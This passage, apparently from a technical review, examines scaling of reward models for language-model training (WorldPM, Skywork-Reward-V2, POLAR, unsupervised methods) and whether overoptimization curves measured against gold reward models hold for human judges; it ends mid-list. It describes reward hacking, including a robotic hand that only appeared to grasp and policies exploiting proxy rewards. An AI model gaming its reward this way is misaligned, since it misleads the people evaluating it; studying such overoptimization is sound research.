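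The group also compared two 72-billion-parameter reward models, one with WorldPM training and one without, by using each to train a 32-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. Both reward models were first fine-tuned on Alibaba's own comparisons. On in-house tests judged by a language model, the policy trained with WorldPM scored 78.1 against 73.5 for creative writing and 64.5 against 56.6 for coding. On MT-Bench, a public test of conversation, the difference was negligible (8.62 against 8.56). The gain in creative writing is notable because losses on subjective tests were flat, but it comes from a single pair of models, and the judging method resembles that of Arena Hard, whose instructions favor concise answers.

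### Curated against uncurated pairs

A second large study appears to contradict the idea that raw quantity helps. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and tried to correct the labels. People first verified a small set using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled similar pairs, with the human-verified ones as examples in the prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on the result and focused the next round on its mistakes. After eight rounds and about 1 million pairs, reward models and language models curated the rest automatically, which left 26 million pairs.

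Liu and colleagues compared curated and uncurated data on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. A reward model trained with 12 million additional uncurated pairs did not beat the one trained on the small seed set. With curated pairs, the average benchmark score kept rising as the dataset grew. About 290,000 pairs (1.8%) from this early version were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

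In a test on one round of curation, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the seed model's score, while human curation added 2.3. The size of the gain also depended on how people worked. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised a score of 71.0 by 0.4 points, while those who followed the full protocol with search and other tools raised it by 3.2. Each method used a different subset of pairs, and the subsets differed by up to 0.6 points before curation, so the 0.4-point gain may be chance, but the 3.2-point gain is not.

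Liu's group say their result partly agrees with WorldPM's flat subjective trend, but the two experiments are hard to compare. WorldPM drew on a single forum with fairly strict moderation, whose votes at least follow one consistent standard. The uncurated Skywork pool combined dozens of sources, many labeled by language models, and labels that follow different standards can cancel out. WorldPM's filtering results fit this explanation, since filtering helped a lot with Quora data but only a little with StackExchange data.

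The order of training may be just as important. Wang's group trained on votes first and curated comparisons last, and Cohere likewise put its lower-quality data first for Command A. The Skywork seed set had only about 80,000 pairs before filtering, so the 12 million uncurated pairs would have far outnumbered it in a joint training run. One test would be to pretrain on the 12 million pairs and then fine-tune on the seed set. If that beat training on the seed set alone, the uncurated pairs would be useful for pretraining.

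The two groups also treat contradictory labels in opposite ways. Liu and colleagues reversed discarded pairs and put them back into training, which raised the average score of their best 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from 85.8 to 88.6. Wang's group had seen that reversed pairs were as informative as the rest, but kept the original votes on principle. The Skywork gain favours correcting labels, but language models helped choose the training labels and also labelled some of the benchmarks, so part of the gain may reflect agreement between similar judges. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) gives noisy pairs different weights instead of discarding or reversing them.

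The Skywork models also provide a small sweep over size on curated data. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters averaged 70.9, 75.2, 77.8 and 79.3 over seven benchmarks, so the gain per doubling fell from 2.9 points to 2.1 and then to 1.5. The sweeps of 2020–2022 were too short to show this flattening, although a score with a ceiling of 100 must flatten eventually. The 8-billion Llama model, trained on the same pairs, scored 85.8. It beat the Qwen3 model of the same size by 6.5 points, more than Qwen3 gained from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so a curve fitted to one family would have predicted the other badly.

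*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (January 2026) still listed how preference learning scales with model and data size as an open problem, including whether there is a "Chinchilla" for alignment. The WorldPM runs already include losses at many dataset sizes for three models. Fitting a joint law to them would require recalibrated values from the original checkpoints and at least one or two more model sizes between 7 and 72 billion parameters, where results on the objective tests change most.

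## Reward-model pretraining without preference labels

WorldPM needed no hired labelers, but people still had to vote on every answer. Labels can also come from facts the developer already knows, such as which language model wrote a response or which passage followed which in a document. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, released in July 2025 by researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, describes POLAR (Policy Discriminative Learning), a method that uses which model wrote each response as the label. The paper fits power laws in both parameters and compute.

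### How POLAR makes its comparisons

1. The group takes the opening of a document from an ordinary pretraining corpus, between 1 and 1,024 tokens long, as the prompt.
2. They draw two language models at random from a pool of 184.
3. The first model writes two continuations, a reference a₁ and a candidate a₂. The second model writes one candidate, b.
4. The reward model reads the prompt, the reference and one candidate, and returns a score. Training pushes the score of a₂ above the score of b.

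The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the reference as an extra input:

loss = −log σ[r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b)]

Fine-tuning on human rankings comes next. Staff ranked three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best response becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst.

The size of the pretraining stage depends only on computing power, because no person takes part in it. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in their conference slides for *Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* that developers can sample policies "freely". The 7-billion-parameter POLAR model trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of generated text. With responses of at most 4,096 tokens, that is well over 200 million comparisons, compared with 15 million for WorldPM. The labels are also always correct, because the developer knows which model wrote each response.

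However, generating the text takes a lot of compute. A language model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it generates, a third of what training takes. Generating a token with a 21-billion-parameter model therefore takes about as much compute as training the 7-billion-parameter reward model on it. The pool includes models of up to 72 billion parameters, and the researchers expect data preparation to require considerably more compute than it does for an ordinary language model.

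### What the score measures

We can work out which score minimizes the pretraining loss. Let P₊(y) be the probability that the model behind the reference writes response y, and P₋(y) the probability that the other model does. Since the reward model has to guess both writers, each is an average over the pool. If we treat the two candidates as independent draws, the probability that y₁ is the one from the reference's writer is

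P₊(y₁)P₋(y₂) / [P₊(y₁)P₋(y₂) + P₊(y₂)P₋(y₁)]

The Bradley–Terry model gives exactly this probability when

r(y) = log[P₊(y)/P₋(y)]

The ideal score is therefore the log of how much more likely the response is to come from the model that wrote the reference than from another model in the pool. This score does not include a measure of quality, so if a poor model wrote the reference, the ideal reward model gives higher scores to responses typical of poor models.

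The group's justification for using such a score as a reward starts from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β. The best policy π* for a reward r satisfies

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + constant

where π₀ is the starting policy. A developer who wants the policy to become π* should therefore reward it with the log ratio between π* and π₀. POLAR's ideal score has the same form, with the reference's writer in place of π* and the rest of the pool in place of π₀. This is a good reason to expect a useful signal, but the match is loose. One response identifies its writer only roughly, and the average of the pool can be very different from the policy in training.

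An example from the paper shows how strongly the reference affects the score, even after fine-tuning. The prompt asks how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference is one sentence that correctly says three. An exact copy of the reference scores 0.69, and a slightly reworded correct sentence scores −1.34. A correct answer that spells out the word and counts the letters scores −6.48, which is much closer to the score of a plainly wrong answer (−9.52) than to that of the copy. The answers are ranked sensibly, but a person would probably see little difference in quality between the correct ones.

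### The laws in parameters and compute

The researchers trained five reward models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens and fitted

L = 0.9·N^−0.0425 (R² = 0.9886)

L = 2.4·C^−0.0342 (R² = 0.9912)

L is the validation loss, N the number of parameters and C the training compute. The first law applies when there is enough data for each model size. The second describes the lowest loss reached for a given amount of compute.

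Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 2.9%, and doubling the compute lowers it by 2.3%. Increasing the compute tenfold lowers it by 7.6%. If the laws held that far, halving the loss would take 12 million times as many parameters or about 600 million times as much compute. That extrapolation is doubtful because the loss may have a floor.

Both laws describe how well a reward model can distinguish between language models, not how well it predicts human preferences. Under the first law, the loss falls from 0.424 at 50 million parameters to 0.373 at 1 billion. A calibrated reward model with these losses would pick the response from the right language model at most 85% of the time at the smaller size and 88% at the larger. These percentages are not comparable to accuracy on human comparisons, which are difficult because people disagree.

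The difficulty depends on which models are in the pool. Of its 184 members, 78 are checkpoints from a single training run of InternLM3-8B. If the group drew uniformly from the 131 base models, which include these checkpoints and generated almost all the text, 35% of the comparisons would be between two checkpoints of that run. If no reward model could tell any of these checkpoints apart, those comparisons alone would give the loss a floor of 0.24. The true floor is probably lower, since early and late checkpoints generate quite different text. But adding or removing similar models would change both the floor and the fitted exponent, so a developer with a different pool would need to refit the law.

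### Units of compute and the released models

The compute axis in the paper is labeled "Flop/s-days" and runs from about 10¹⁸ to 10²¹, but C must be in plain operations. One flop/s-day is one operation per second for a day, or 86,400 operations, so the top of the axis would be almost 10²⁶ operations if the label were correct. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens uses only 3.2 × 10²⁰.

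The two laws disagree even with this correction. The table shows both laws applied to the largest model in the sweep and to the two models the group released.

| Reward model | Training tokens | Operations | Loss by parameter law | Loss by compute law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 54 billion | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.373 | 0.477 |
| 1.8 billion | 0.94 trillion | 1.0 × 10²² | 0.364 | 0.424 |
| 7 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.5 × 10²³ | 0.343 | 0.387 |

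At 1 billion parameters, the two laws' predictions differ by 0.10, twice the total improvement across the parameter sweep. Rounding in the published constants is far too small to explain this gap. Perhaps the group used different validation data for the two fits, or took the compute points from the middle of training, before learning rate decay had lowered the loss. The compute split derived earlier from the two exponents is meaningful only if both laws describe the same loss.

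The paper shows the released models' training loss declining steadily but does not compare the final values with what either line predicts. The 7-billion-parameter model used nearly 500 times as much compute as the largest model in the sweep, so the comparison would have been a demanding test of the laws. Both released models trained on more than 500 tokens per parameter, about ten times the ratio for the largest model in the sweep. A law that describes compute-optimal training may not apply to models trained for so long relative to their size.

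The fitted compute, C, also seems to leave out the language-model pretraining before POLAR. The released models started from InternLM2.5 networks trained on 2.5 and 4 trillion tokens, which took about 2.7 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²³ operations. POLAR therefore accounts for 27% of the combined total for the smaller model and 47% for the larger one. These shares are large enough to make compute a sensible resource to fit, unlike in ordinary fine-tuning on comparisons. However, a developer starting without a language model would need two to four times C.

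The group fitted two further laws, for the best learning rate and batch size:

learning rate = 0.0002306·N^0.01125·D_p^−0.66587·D_rm^0.33916

batch size = 31.9·N^0.069·D_rm^0.530

N is the number of model parameters, D_p the number of tokens in language-model pretraining, and D_rm the number of tokens in POLAR pretraining. The best learning rate hardly depends on N but falls by 37% when D_p doubles, so networks with longer pretraining need smaller updates. The paper gives N, D_p and D_rm in millions, which cannot be right, because the batch-size formula would then give about 79,000 for the 1.8-billion-parameter model, while the group used 1,940. With D_p and D_rm in billions and N in millions, the formula gives about 2,000, and the predicted learning rate also matches the one used.

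### Similar preference accuracy, different policies

The group tested the fine-tuned models on RMB, the benchmark labeled mostly by GPT-4. They gave each model the top-ranked response as a reference and had it choose between the second and third. On science and technology questions, the 1.8-billion-parameter model scored 79.8% and the 7-billion one 81.0%. Both scored 85.5% on creative writing. The science percentages are consistent with a test of 84 questions, in which case the two models differ by one correct answer.

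The researchers then used both as rewards for PPO, with four different starting policies. The table gives average scores over 20 benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | 1.8-billion POLAR | 7-billion POLAR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | 52.71 | 56.33 | 3.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 60.35 | 60.90 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 68.55 | 70.47 | 1.92 |

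For the Llama policy, the larger reward model was much better. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* treats this as a warning that preference tests miss important differences between reward models. This agrees with the weak link that Frick's and Razin's groups found between accuracy and the performance of trained policies. The fitted law could not have predicted the result either, because the 5.6% lower loss it gives for the larger model went with a gain of half a point for one policy and 3.6 points for another.

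About 60% of the Llama difference comes from three benchmarks, AlpacaEval, WildBench and Arena-Hard, in which language models judge the responses. The AlpacaEval score alone rose from 50 to 72. Style may account for some of this, because AlpacaEval tends to reward longer responses. The 7-billion-parameter model also had almost four times as much POLAR training data and started from a language model with more pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

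An ablation on the InternLM3 policy shows how much each part of the method contributed.

| Reward model for the InternLM3 policy | 1.8 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Full POLAR | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Fine-tuning only, with references | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Fine-tuning only, without references | 57.60 | 59.73 |

Pretraining added 3.2 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger, although the models without it were competitive on preference accuracy. Increasing model size added 1.3 points without pretraining but only 0.6 with it, when both used references. This is some evidence against the paper's claim that the method scales especially well, but it comes from a single policy, on which size mattered little.

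References added another 1.0 to 1.9 points. In reinforcement learning they came from GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and two DeepSeek models, so a POLAR reward partly measures how closely the policy resembles a stronger model. Imitating the same references directly through supervised fine-tuning worked much less well, leaving the InternLM3 policy at 56.44, no better than before. But the need for references weakens comparisons with other reward models. The Llama policy reached only 49.64 with WorldPM as the reward, but WorldPM was not trained to use references.

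Human rankings were still necessary. On the preference test, the 1.8-billion-parameter model averaged 66.3% after pretraining alone and 74.0% after fine-tuning. Measuring the candidate's similarity to the reference with an OpenAI text-embedding model gave 65.5%. Pretraining, the stage that follows the fitted laws, therefore produced a model that predicted preferences about as well as a general similarity measure, and it did clearly better only after fine-tuning on human rankings. The group reports accuracy after pretraining alone for only one model size, so how preference accuracy grows as pretraining loss falls is unknown.

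### True and mismatched continuations

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, do without generated text as well. They split web pages about mathematics into 1,536-token pieces and use the first 512 tokens of each piece as the prompt. The true continuation is the preferred response, and the continuations of the other pieces in the same training batch are the rejected responses. The reward model takes a prompt and a response as input, as usual, and needs no reference.

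A batch of B pieces gives B(B − 1) comparisons, so the number of comparisons depends on the batch size as well as the amount of text. The group's 11 million tokens make about 7,200 pieces, which yield 50,000 comparisons in batches of 8 and 220,000 in batches of 32. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the peak gain on RewardBench 2 was 1.0 point with batches of 8, 6.7 with 16 and 7.7 with 32. Anyone fitting a scaling law for this method would have to state whether D counts tokens or comparisons.

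The choice of rejected responses mattered even more. When the group cut the text only at the ends of sentences, the gain dropped from 7.7 points to 0.8. They attribute the drop to a side effect of this procedure, which discarded many pieces and left batches of unrelated passages. With free cutting, a batch often contained neighbouring pieces of one document, and the reward model had to follow the argument to tell which continuation belonged where. Changing the source of the text mattered less, and the gain was 5.3 points on a noisier collection of mathematical pages.

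The 7.7-point gain is the difference between a model's highest benchmark score during training and its score before training, when its scoring head was still random. Five such random heads averaged about 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, with a 95% interval for the mean from 22.3% to 29.7%. Individual starting scores therefore vary by three points or more, a large fraction of the gain. The trained models also scored well below the best reward model that Malik's group tested, which reached 84.1%. Llama networks with 1 and 3 billion parameters scored 33.2% and 36.2%, and Qwen2.5 networks with 3 and 7 billion scored 46.2% and 57.0%.

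Accuracy rose fairly steadily with more text, but Fan and colleagues present learning curves, not a fitted equation. The four networks would not support a scaling law in parameter count either, because they come from two families, one of base models and one of instruction-tuned models, and the largest was trained with a different batch size. At 3 billion parameters, the Qwen model beat the Llama model by ten points, far more than the Llama family gained from tripling in size.

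The group adds a small penalty on the square of every score to stop scores from drifting to large values, and this also reduced overoptimization. Without the penalty, the peak gain on RewardBench 2 was only slightly lower, at 6.4 points. But when the model was used for best-of-n selection on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose at first, then declined, and eventually fell below random choice, all within 32 samples (2.5 nats of KL divergence). With the penalty, accuracy rose and levelled off. This is another case in which benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to robustness.

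The group also used its 7-billion-parameter reward model for reinforcement learning, which improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy from 26.8% to 42.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. A reward model from the Skywork series, trained on 26 million curated pairs, produced about the same improvement. But the group's network with an untrained scoring head also raised the policy to 39.9%, so most of the improvement did not come from what the reward model had learned from the text. Perhaps almost any reward taught this policy to give its answers in the expected format. An 8-billion-parameter policy that started at 42.3% reached 43.7% with the trained reward model and 42.8% with the untrained one.

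Training without preference labels also saves little money compared with using labels from a language model. Fan and colleagues estimate that generating and labelling ten public preference datasets with GPT-4o costs about $5,700 for 850,000 comparisons, or two thirds of a cent each. Labels from people cost far more, but a developer who accepts labels from a language model can buy a million comparisons for less than $7,000, so methods without labels have to compete on quality.

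*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* takes the idea to models that handle both images and text.

The reward model in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) is a linear head on an intermediate layer of a frozen network. The rejected responses are altered captions of the same image, or pictures generated from an altered prompt with the same random seed. Each differs from the chosen response in one controlled respect, so the developer decides what the reward model learns by choosing what to alter.

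### Self-labelling and reward models that reason

Other methods use unlabelled text to prepare reward models that generate their judgements as text. *GRAM* (2025) pretrains such a model on unlabelled data before fine-tuning, at a scale it describes as much smaller than that of language models. *GRAM-R$^2$* (2025) extends this to reward models that write out their reasoning. It trains a model on labelled comparisons, uses that model to label more comparisons, and adds them to the training set. This makes the supply of comparisons almost unlimited, as with POLAR, but the predicted labels may be wrong. If the first model makes a consistent mistake, such as preferring long answers, the new data will contain the same mistake, and adding more of this data will not correct it.

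No established law seems to relate compute to the performance of reasoning reward models. The ratings in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* come closest, but the paper's equations use model size. Compute would be harder to define for these models because they use it for every judgement as well as for training. A reward model that reads 1,000 tokens and returns a score performs about 2,000 operations per parameter. If it also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs about 4,000. Sampling eight such judgements and averaging them raises the total to about 18,000, since the model needs to read the input only once. A developer can improve accuracy by using more compute either once, during training, or each time the model scores a response, so a useful law would need a separate term for each.

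## Whether trends against a gold reward model hold for human preferences

Every overoptimization law described so far uses a network's score as the measure of true quality. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model to avoid the cost of human labels, which leaves open whether human labels would have produced the same curves.

### What the same curves would cost with people

By the earlier estimate, curves for eight reward models at ten levels of optimization would take 200,000 human comparisons, or 2,500 per point. With 2,500 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of √(0.25/2,500), or one percentage point. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator that replaces human labelers with language models. The paper gives a price of $6 for 1,000 simulated labels and 50 times as much for human labels, or about 30 cents per human label. At that price, the curves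 would cost $60,000, and 90,000 training comparisons would add $27,000.

An error of one percentage point could still hide the decline. In the earlier best-of-n example, the gold score falls from 0.75 at its peak to 0.70 at 60,000 samples. If one unit of gold score equals one unit on the Bradley–Terry scale, the win rate against the starting policy falls only from 67.9% to 66.8%. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes almost 15,000 comparisons at each of the two points. Gao et al. also give small effects as a reason human labels would be so expensive.

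A gold model can also score every response in a pool, which gives smooth estimates for all values of n at once. Coste and colleagues generated and scored 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts in about 700 GPU hours. Human labels for those responses would have cost $3.75 million, even at 30 cents per label and one label per response.

### How a gold model differs from people

Human labels are noisy, unlike the training labels in Gao's main experiments, where the response with the higher gold score always wins. At the 72% agreement that Stiennon's group measured, a human label carries about 44% of the information of a perfect one, by the estimate given earlier. The threshold of 2,000 comparisons would rise to about 4,500. The data exponent should stay the same, because replacing D with 0.44D in B/D^β changes only the coefficient B, which grows by 26% when β = 0.28. But human disagreement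 also raises the loss floor, and a researcher who fits a power law without a floor will find an exponent that is too small. If the floor is 0.5 and the avoidable loss is 0.1, the slope on a log-log plot is a sixth of the true exponent. At a fixed number of comparisons, noisy labels also produce a worse proxy, so the peak should be lower and come earlier.

Noise in the final judgements is less harmful. If judges reverse a random quarter of their verdicts, a true win rate w appears as 0.25 + 0.5w. The win-rate curve is then half as tall, so measuring it takes about four times as many labels, but it still peaks at the same KL divergence.

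A gold model's labels also all come from one set of scores, while human labelers differ in their preferences. Suppose 70% of labelers always prefer the longer answer and 30% always prefer the shorter one. A long answer beats a medium one 70% of the time, and a medium one beats a short one 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model adds the two margins and predicts that the long answer beats the short one 84% of the time, but the true figure is still 70%. No set of scores fits all three comparisons, so some loss remains however many parameters or comparisons the developer adds. A gold model's labels never conflict in this way. Disagreement among labelers also limits how high a curve measured with human preferences can rise, since no policy in this example could win more than 70% of comparisons by changing its length.

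A large enough proxy could in principle reproduce the gold model's scores exactly, because the gold model is itself a network with a scalar head, but this may not be possible for human preferences. The loss and β may keep falling against a gold model at sizes where progress measured against human preferences would have levelled off. Extrapolating from the gold results would then overestimate both the peak human preference score and the amount of optimization at which it occurs.

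Shared ancestry has a similar effect. All of Gao's models came from the GPT-3 family, and related networks probably make similar mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues found an example by having labelers improve summaries with small edits. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. If a gold model and its proxies both overvalue length in this way, a policy that pads its responses will raise both scores, and the gold curve will peak too high and too late.

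Newer gold-model experiments reduce this problem by using proxy and gold models from different families. Coste's group trained Pythia proxies against a gold model built on LLaMA, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used Qwen proxies with a Llama gold model. Overoptimization still occurred in the Coste experiments, so it does not depend on a common base model. But all of these models learned from large collections of public text, so proxy and gold models from different families could still share biases from that text.

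Labels can also differ from what people want. Gao's group call this the main limitation of their work, because it is a second source of overoptimization that their setup does not capture. They cite a robotic hand from earlier research that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Similarly, the crowdworkers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* often preferred language model replies containing web links that did not work, despite instructions that lying isn't helpful. Replacing the gold model with ordinary labelers would not solve this problem, because they would make the same mistakes as judges, and true quality would probably peak before their ratings did.

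Most of these differences suggest that experiments with people would show a higher data threshold and a lower, earlier peak. One could have the opposite effect, because at high KL divergence the gold model also has to score responses unlike any it was trained on. If it gives low scores to good but unusual responses, the gold curve will fall even though people would still be satisfied with the responses.

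Gao and colleagues list validating the synthetic setting as future work, and give the correlation between reward models as one reason the results might not transfer. They also mention visually similar results on WebGPT, under a separate item about trying other tasks. Those results suggest that the curves are not specific to InstructGPT's prompts, but they are not evidence about human judges.

### People judging optimized summaries

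The most direct evidence comes from the test mentioned in the first section, in which Stiennon and colleagues had people supply both the training labels and the final judgments. The reward model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 47,000 comparisons. They varied the strength of optimization by changing the KL penalty in PPO. The most heavily optimized policies were very far from the initial policy; the one whose samples the paper prints had a KL divergence of 250 nats. As optimization increased, human preference first rose and then fell, as the gold score later did in Gao's experiments.

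The test used one reward model and the group fitted no equation, so it gives a single human preference curve and doesn't show how that curve changes with model size or data. The paper's other results roughly indicate where the decline matters. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, trained against a newer reward model, was 18 nats from its starting point. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. At that distance, optimization had clearly still improved the summaries overall.

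Stiennon's group also compared best-of-n with PPO. When policies from the two methods had the same average reward, labelers judged them similar in quality, although the PPO policies had moved further in KL divergence. Gao and colleagues later found much the same pattern with a gold model. This supports using a gold model in place of human labelers better than another curve that rises and falls would, because it concerns a specific relation between two methods. However, Stiennon's group reported the result without showing the data.

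A third experiment used best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples, or 6.6 nats. The group selected summaries either with one of three reward models or with ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. According to the labelers, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. So with human judges too, a better proxy could be optimized further before quality declined. ROUGE also became less reliable as the policies improved. It agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised model, but on only about 50% when the summaries came from the model trained with human feedback. For those summaries, the reward models agreed with labelers 62% of the time. Gao's group later used this kind of weakening relation between proxy and true quality to explain β, and this experiment measured it with human judgments.

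### Reward models trained on separate halves of the data

Having people judge every policy is slow, so Bai's group tried a faster check. They split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a set of reward models on each half, in the same seven sizes as in their accuracy sweep. They optimized policies against one set, the "train" models, and scored them with the other, the "test" models, to reveal overfitting much as a held-out dataset does. In one experiment, they trained policies of all seven sizes against the 52-billion-parameter train model. In the other, they trained each policy against the train model of its own size. All seven test models then scored every policy.

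The train and test scores were always close at first, but the test score later fell behind. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model. The second experiment changed policy size and reward model size together, but comparing policies of the same size across the two experiments separates the effects.

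The two halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, and the reward models started from the same pretrained networks, so the group warns that the train and test models may make the same errors. Suppose, for example, that 60% of the variance in the train model's score reflects true quality, 20% comes from errors that both models share, and 20% comes from errors of its own. Under the noise model used earlier, every point that optimization adds to the train score adds 0.8 to the test score but only 0.6 to true quality. The gap between the train and test scores (0.2) is then only half the gap between the train score and true quality (0.4). The same calculation applies to a gold model that shares errors with its proxies.

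Bai's group also asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots of their policies from different stages of training. If the reward model's predictions were right, a 1-point gain in its score would mean a 73% win rate, or 174 Elo points. The policies' ratings from crowdworkers improved significantly during training but did not match the predictions. The group attributes a significant part of the mismatch to distributional shift, a difference between training and test data, so overoptimization does not explain all of it. The part due to this shift would not appear in most gold-model experiments, because their training and test prompts come from the same source.

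### Whether simulated labels need added noise

Dubois and colleagues compared simulated and human labels. Their first simulated annotator, GPT-4 with a single prompt, agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, almost as often as the humans agreed with each other (66%). Yet its labels gave qualitatively different results on overoptimization than human labels did. The group then combined 13 simulated annotators, which varied in language model, prompt format and examples, and flipped 25% of the resulting labels at random. These labels reproduced the overoptimization seen with human feedback.

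The agreement rate alone is therefore a poor test of a substitute for human judgments. GPT-4 probably disagrees with people in fairly consistent ways, which a reward model can learn. Disagreements between people are partly random, and a reward model that fits them learns errors that a policy can exploit.

This seems to conflict with Gao's results, in which proxies trained on noiseless labels were still overoptimized. The size of the proxies may explain the difference. Gao's had at most 3 billion parameters and were trained on labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold model, so they may have been too small to copy it accurately. The AlpacaFarm reward models started from a 7-billion-parameter network and were trained on comparisons for only 10,000 instructions. In a capable reward model, noisy or scarce labels may cause more error than limited size. If so, experiments with small proxies and clean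 labels are a poor guide to how large reward models fail. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

Coste and colleagues varied the label noise within one setup. Overoptimization occurred both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped, but noise made it harder to prevent. Under best-of-n, averaging the scores of five 44-million-parameter proxies was enough to avoid it with clean labels but not with noisy ones. Under PPO with noisy labels, a single proxy needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score, while the conservative ensembles described earlier needed only 0.01. These results support the expectation that noisy training labels make the gold score peak earlier in optimization.

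However, the noise in this experiment was probably stronger than intended. Coste's group flipped 25% of labels because people often disagree about 25% of the time. But disagreement between two people combines the errors of both, so by the agreement formula given earlier, a 25% disagreement rate means that only about 15% of labels are wrong. Two sets of labels with 25% random flips would disagree 37.5% of the time, and each label would carry only half as much information as a label from a dataset with 25% disagreement. For AlpacaFarm, where the human annotators agreed 66% of the time, the same formula gives an error rate of 22%, which is closer to the 25% that Coste's group used.

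Randomly flipping labels imitates one feature of human noise quite well. Stiennon's group found that taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If labelers and researchers all made independent errors at the same rate, agreement would rise to 78%. If people were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, a majority vote would not raise agreement at all. The labels in this dataset therefore behave mostly as if people made independent mistakes.

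But human labels get noisier as the two responses become more alike. Stiennon's researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons and 65% on the hardest, which were between two samples from the same optimized policy. Those figures imply error rates of 11% and 23%. Flipping the same share of labels on all pairs doesn't reproduce this pattern. Sampling each label from the gold model's probabilities, as in the noisy runs of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, is more realistic because it puts most of the errors on close pairs.

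AlpacaFarm also provides the broadest comparison of complete pipelines. Dubois and colleagues trained and evaluated methods such as PPO and best-of-n twice, once with simulated labels and once with human ones. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 across eleven methods. Without the existing models that the group had not trained, the correlation was 0.94, and the R² between the win rates was 0.83. This is good evidence that a varied simulator can pick the better training method, but much weaker evidence about curves, because a simulator can rank methods correctly and still misplace the point where each one's performance peaks.

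### Human training labels with GPT-4 as judge

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* uses training labels from people, taken from the summarization dataset of Stiennon et al., rather than labels from a gold model. GPT-4 then compared the trained policies' summaries with human-written ones. The experiment covered 63 configurations, combining three training methods, three Pythia models (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and seven penalty strengths.

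Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, policies often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter models overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter models were less prone to it. Smaller models also relied more on response length. The effect of size is in the same direction as Gao's, but these methods have no separate reward model, so changing the network's size changes both the policy and the reward it implies.

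These win rates fit Gao's logarithmic form and a quadratic in d about equally well. Their curves are also hard to compare with gold-score curves, because win rates have an upper limit and gold scores do not. On the Bradley–Terry scale, raising the score from 0 to 1 to 2 raises the win rate from 50% to 73% to 88%, so if the score is quadratic in d, the win rate is not. Converting win rates to log odds before fitting would remove much of this distortion. The peak falls at nearly the same d on either scale, because the win rate rises whenever the score does.

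### The shape is better supported than the numbers

It is well established that the true quality of summaries rises and then falls with more optimization, since people judged it directly. The claim that better reward models withstand more optimization also has decent support. Human judges confirmed it in the comparison with ROUGE. In Bai's experiments with split reward models, larger reward models also withstood more optimization, although other reward models did the judging.

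None of these experiments used human judges to measure α or β, or to test the 2,000-comparison threshold, the √(log M) law, or whether β falls with the logarithm of proxy size. In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* still listed a test with human preferences as future work.

The ratio α/β is more likely to transfer to human preferences than α or β alone. The units of the gold score are arbitrary, and changing them multiplies α and β by the same factor, which leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio alone determines where the curve peaks in both laws. A developer could therefore hope to use the ratio from a gold-model experiment to locate the peak, even if the heights of the curves are wrong. But shared errors, noisy labels and mixed tastes can all change the ratio.

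A developer who relies on gold coefficients could optimize well past the point where human-judged quality peaks. In the earlier best-of-n example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.12, the gold score peaks at 0.75 with about 1,400 samples. If β were 50% higher for human preferences, with α unchanged, human-judged quality would peak at 0.50 with only about 43 samples. Drawing 1,400 samples would give 0.375, about the same as drawing four or five. Until someone has measured the human coefficients, developers should treat a peak predicted from gold scores as an upper limit on how far to optimize, and check with people well before reaching it.

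### An experiment that would settle the question

Half of the test needs no new human labels. Stiennon's group released about 65,000 human comparisons, and researchers could reuse them as follows:

1. Train a gold model on half of the comparisons, starting from a different model family than the proxies.
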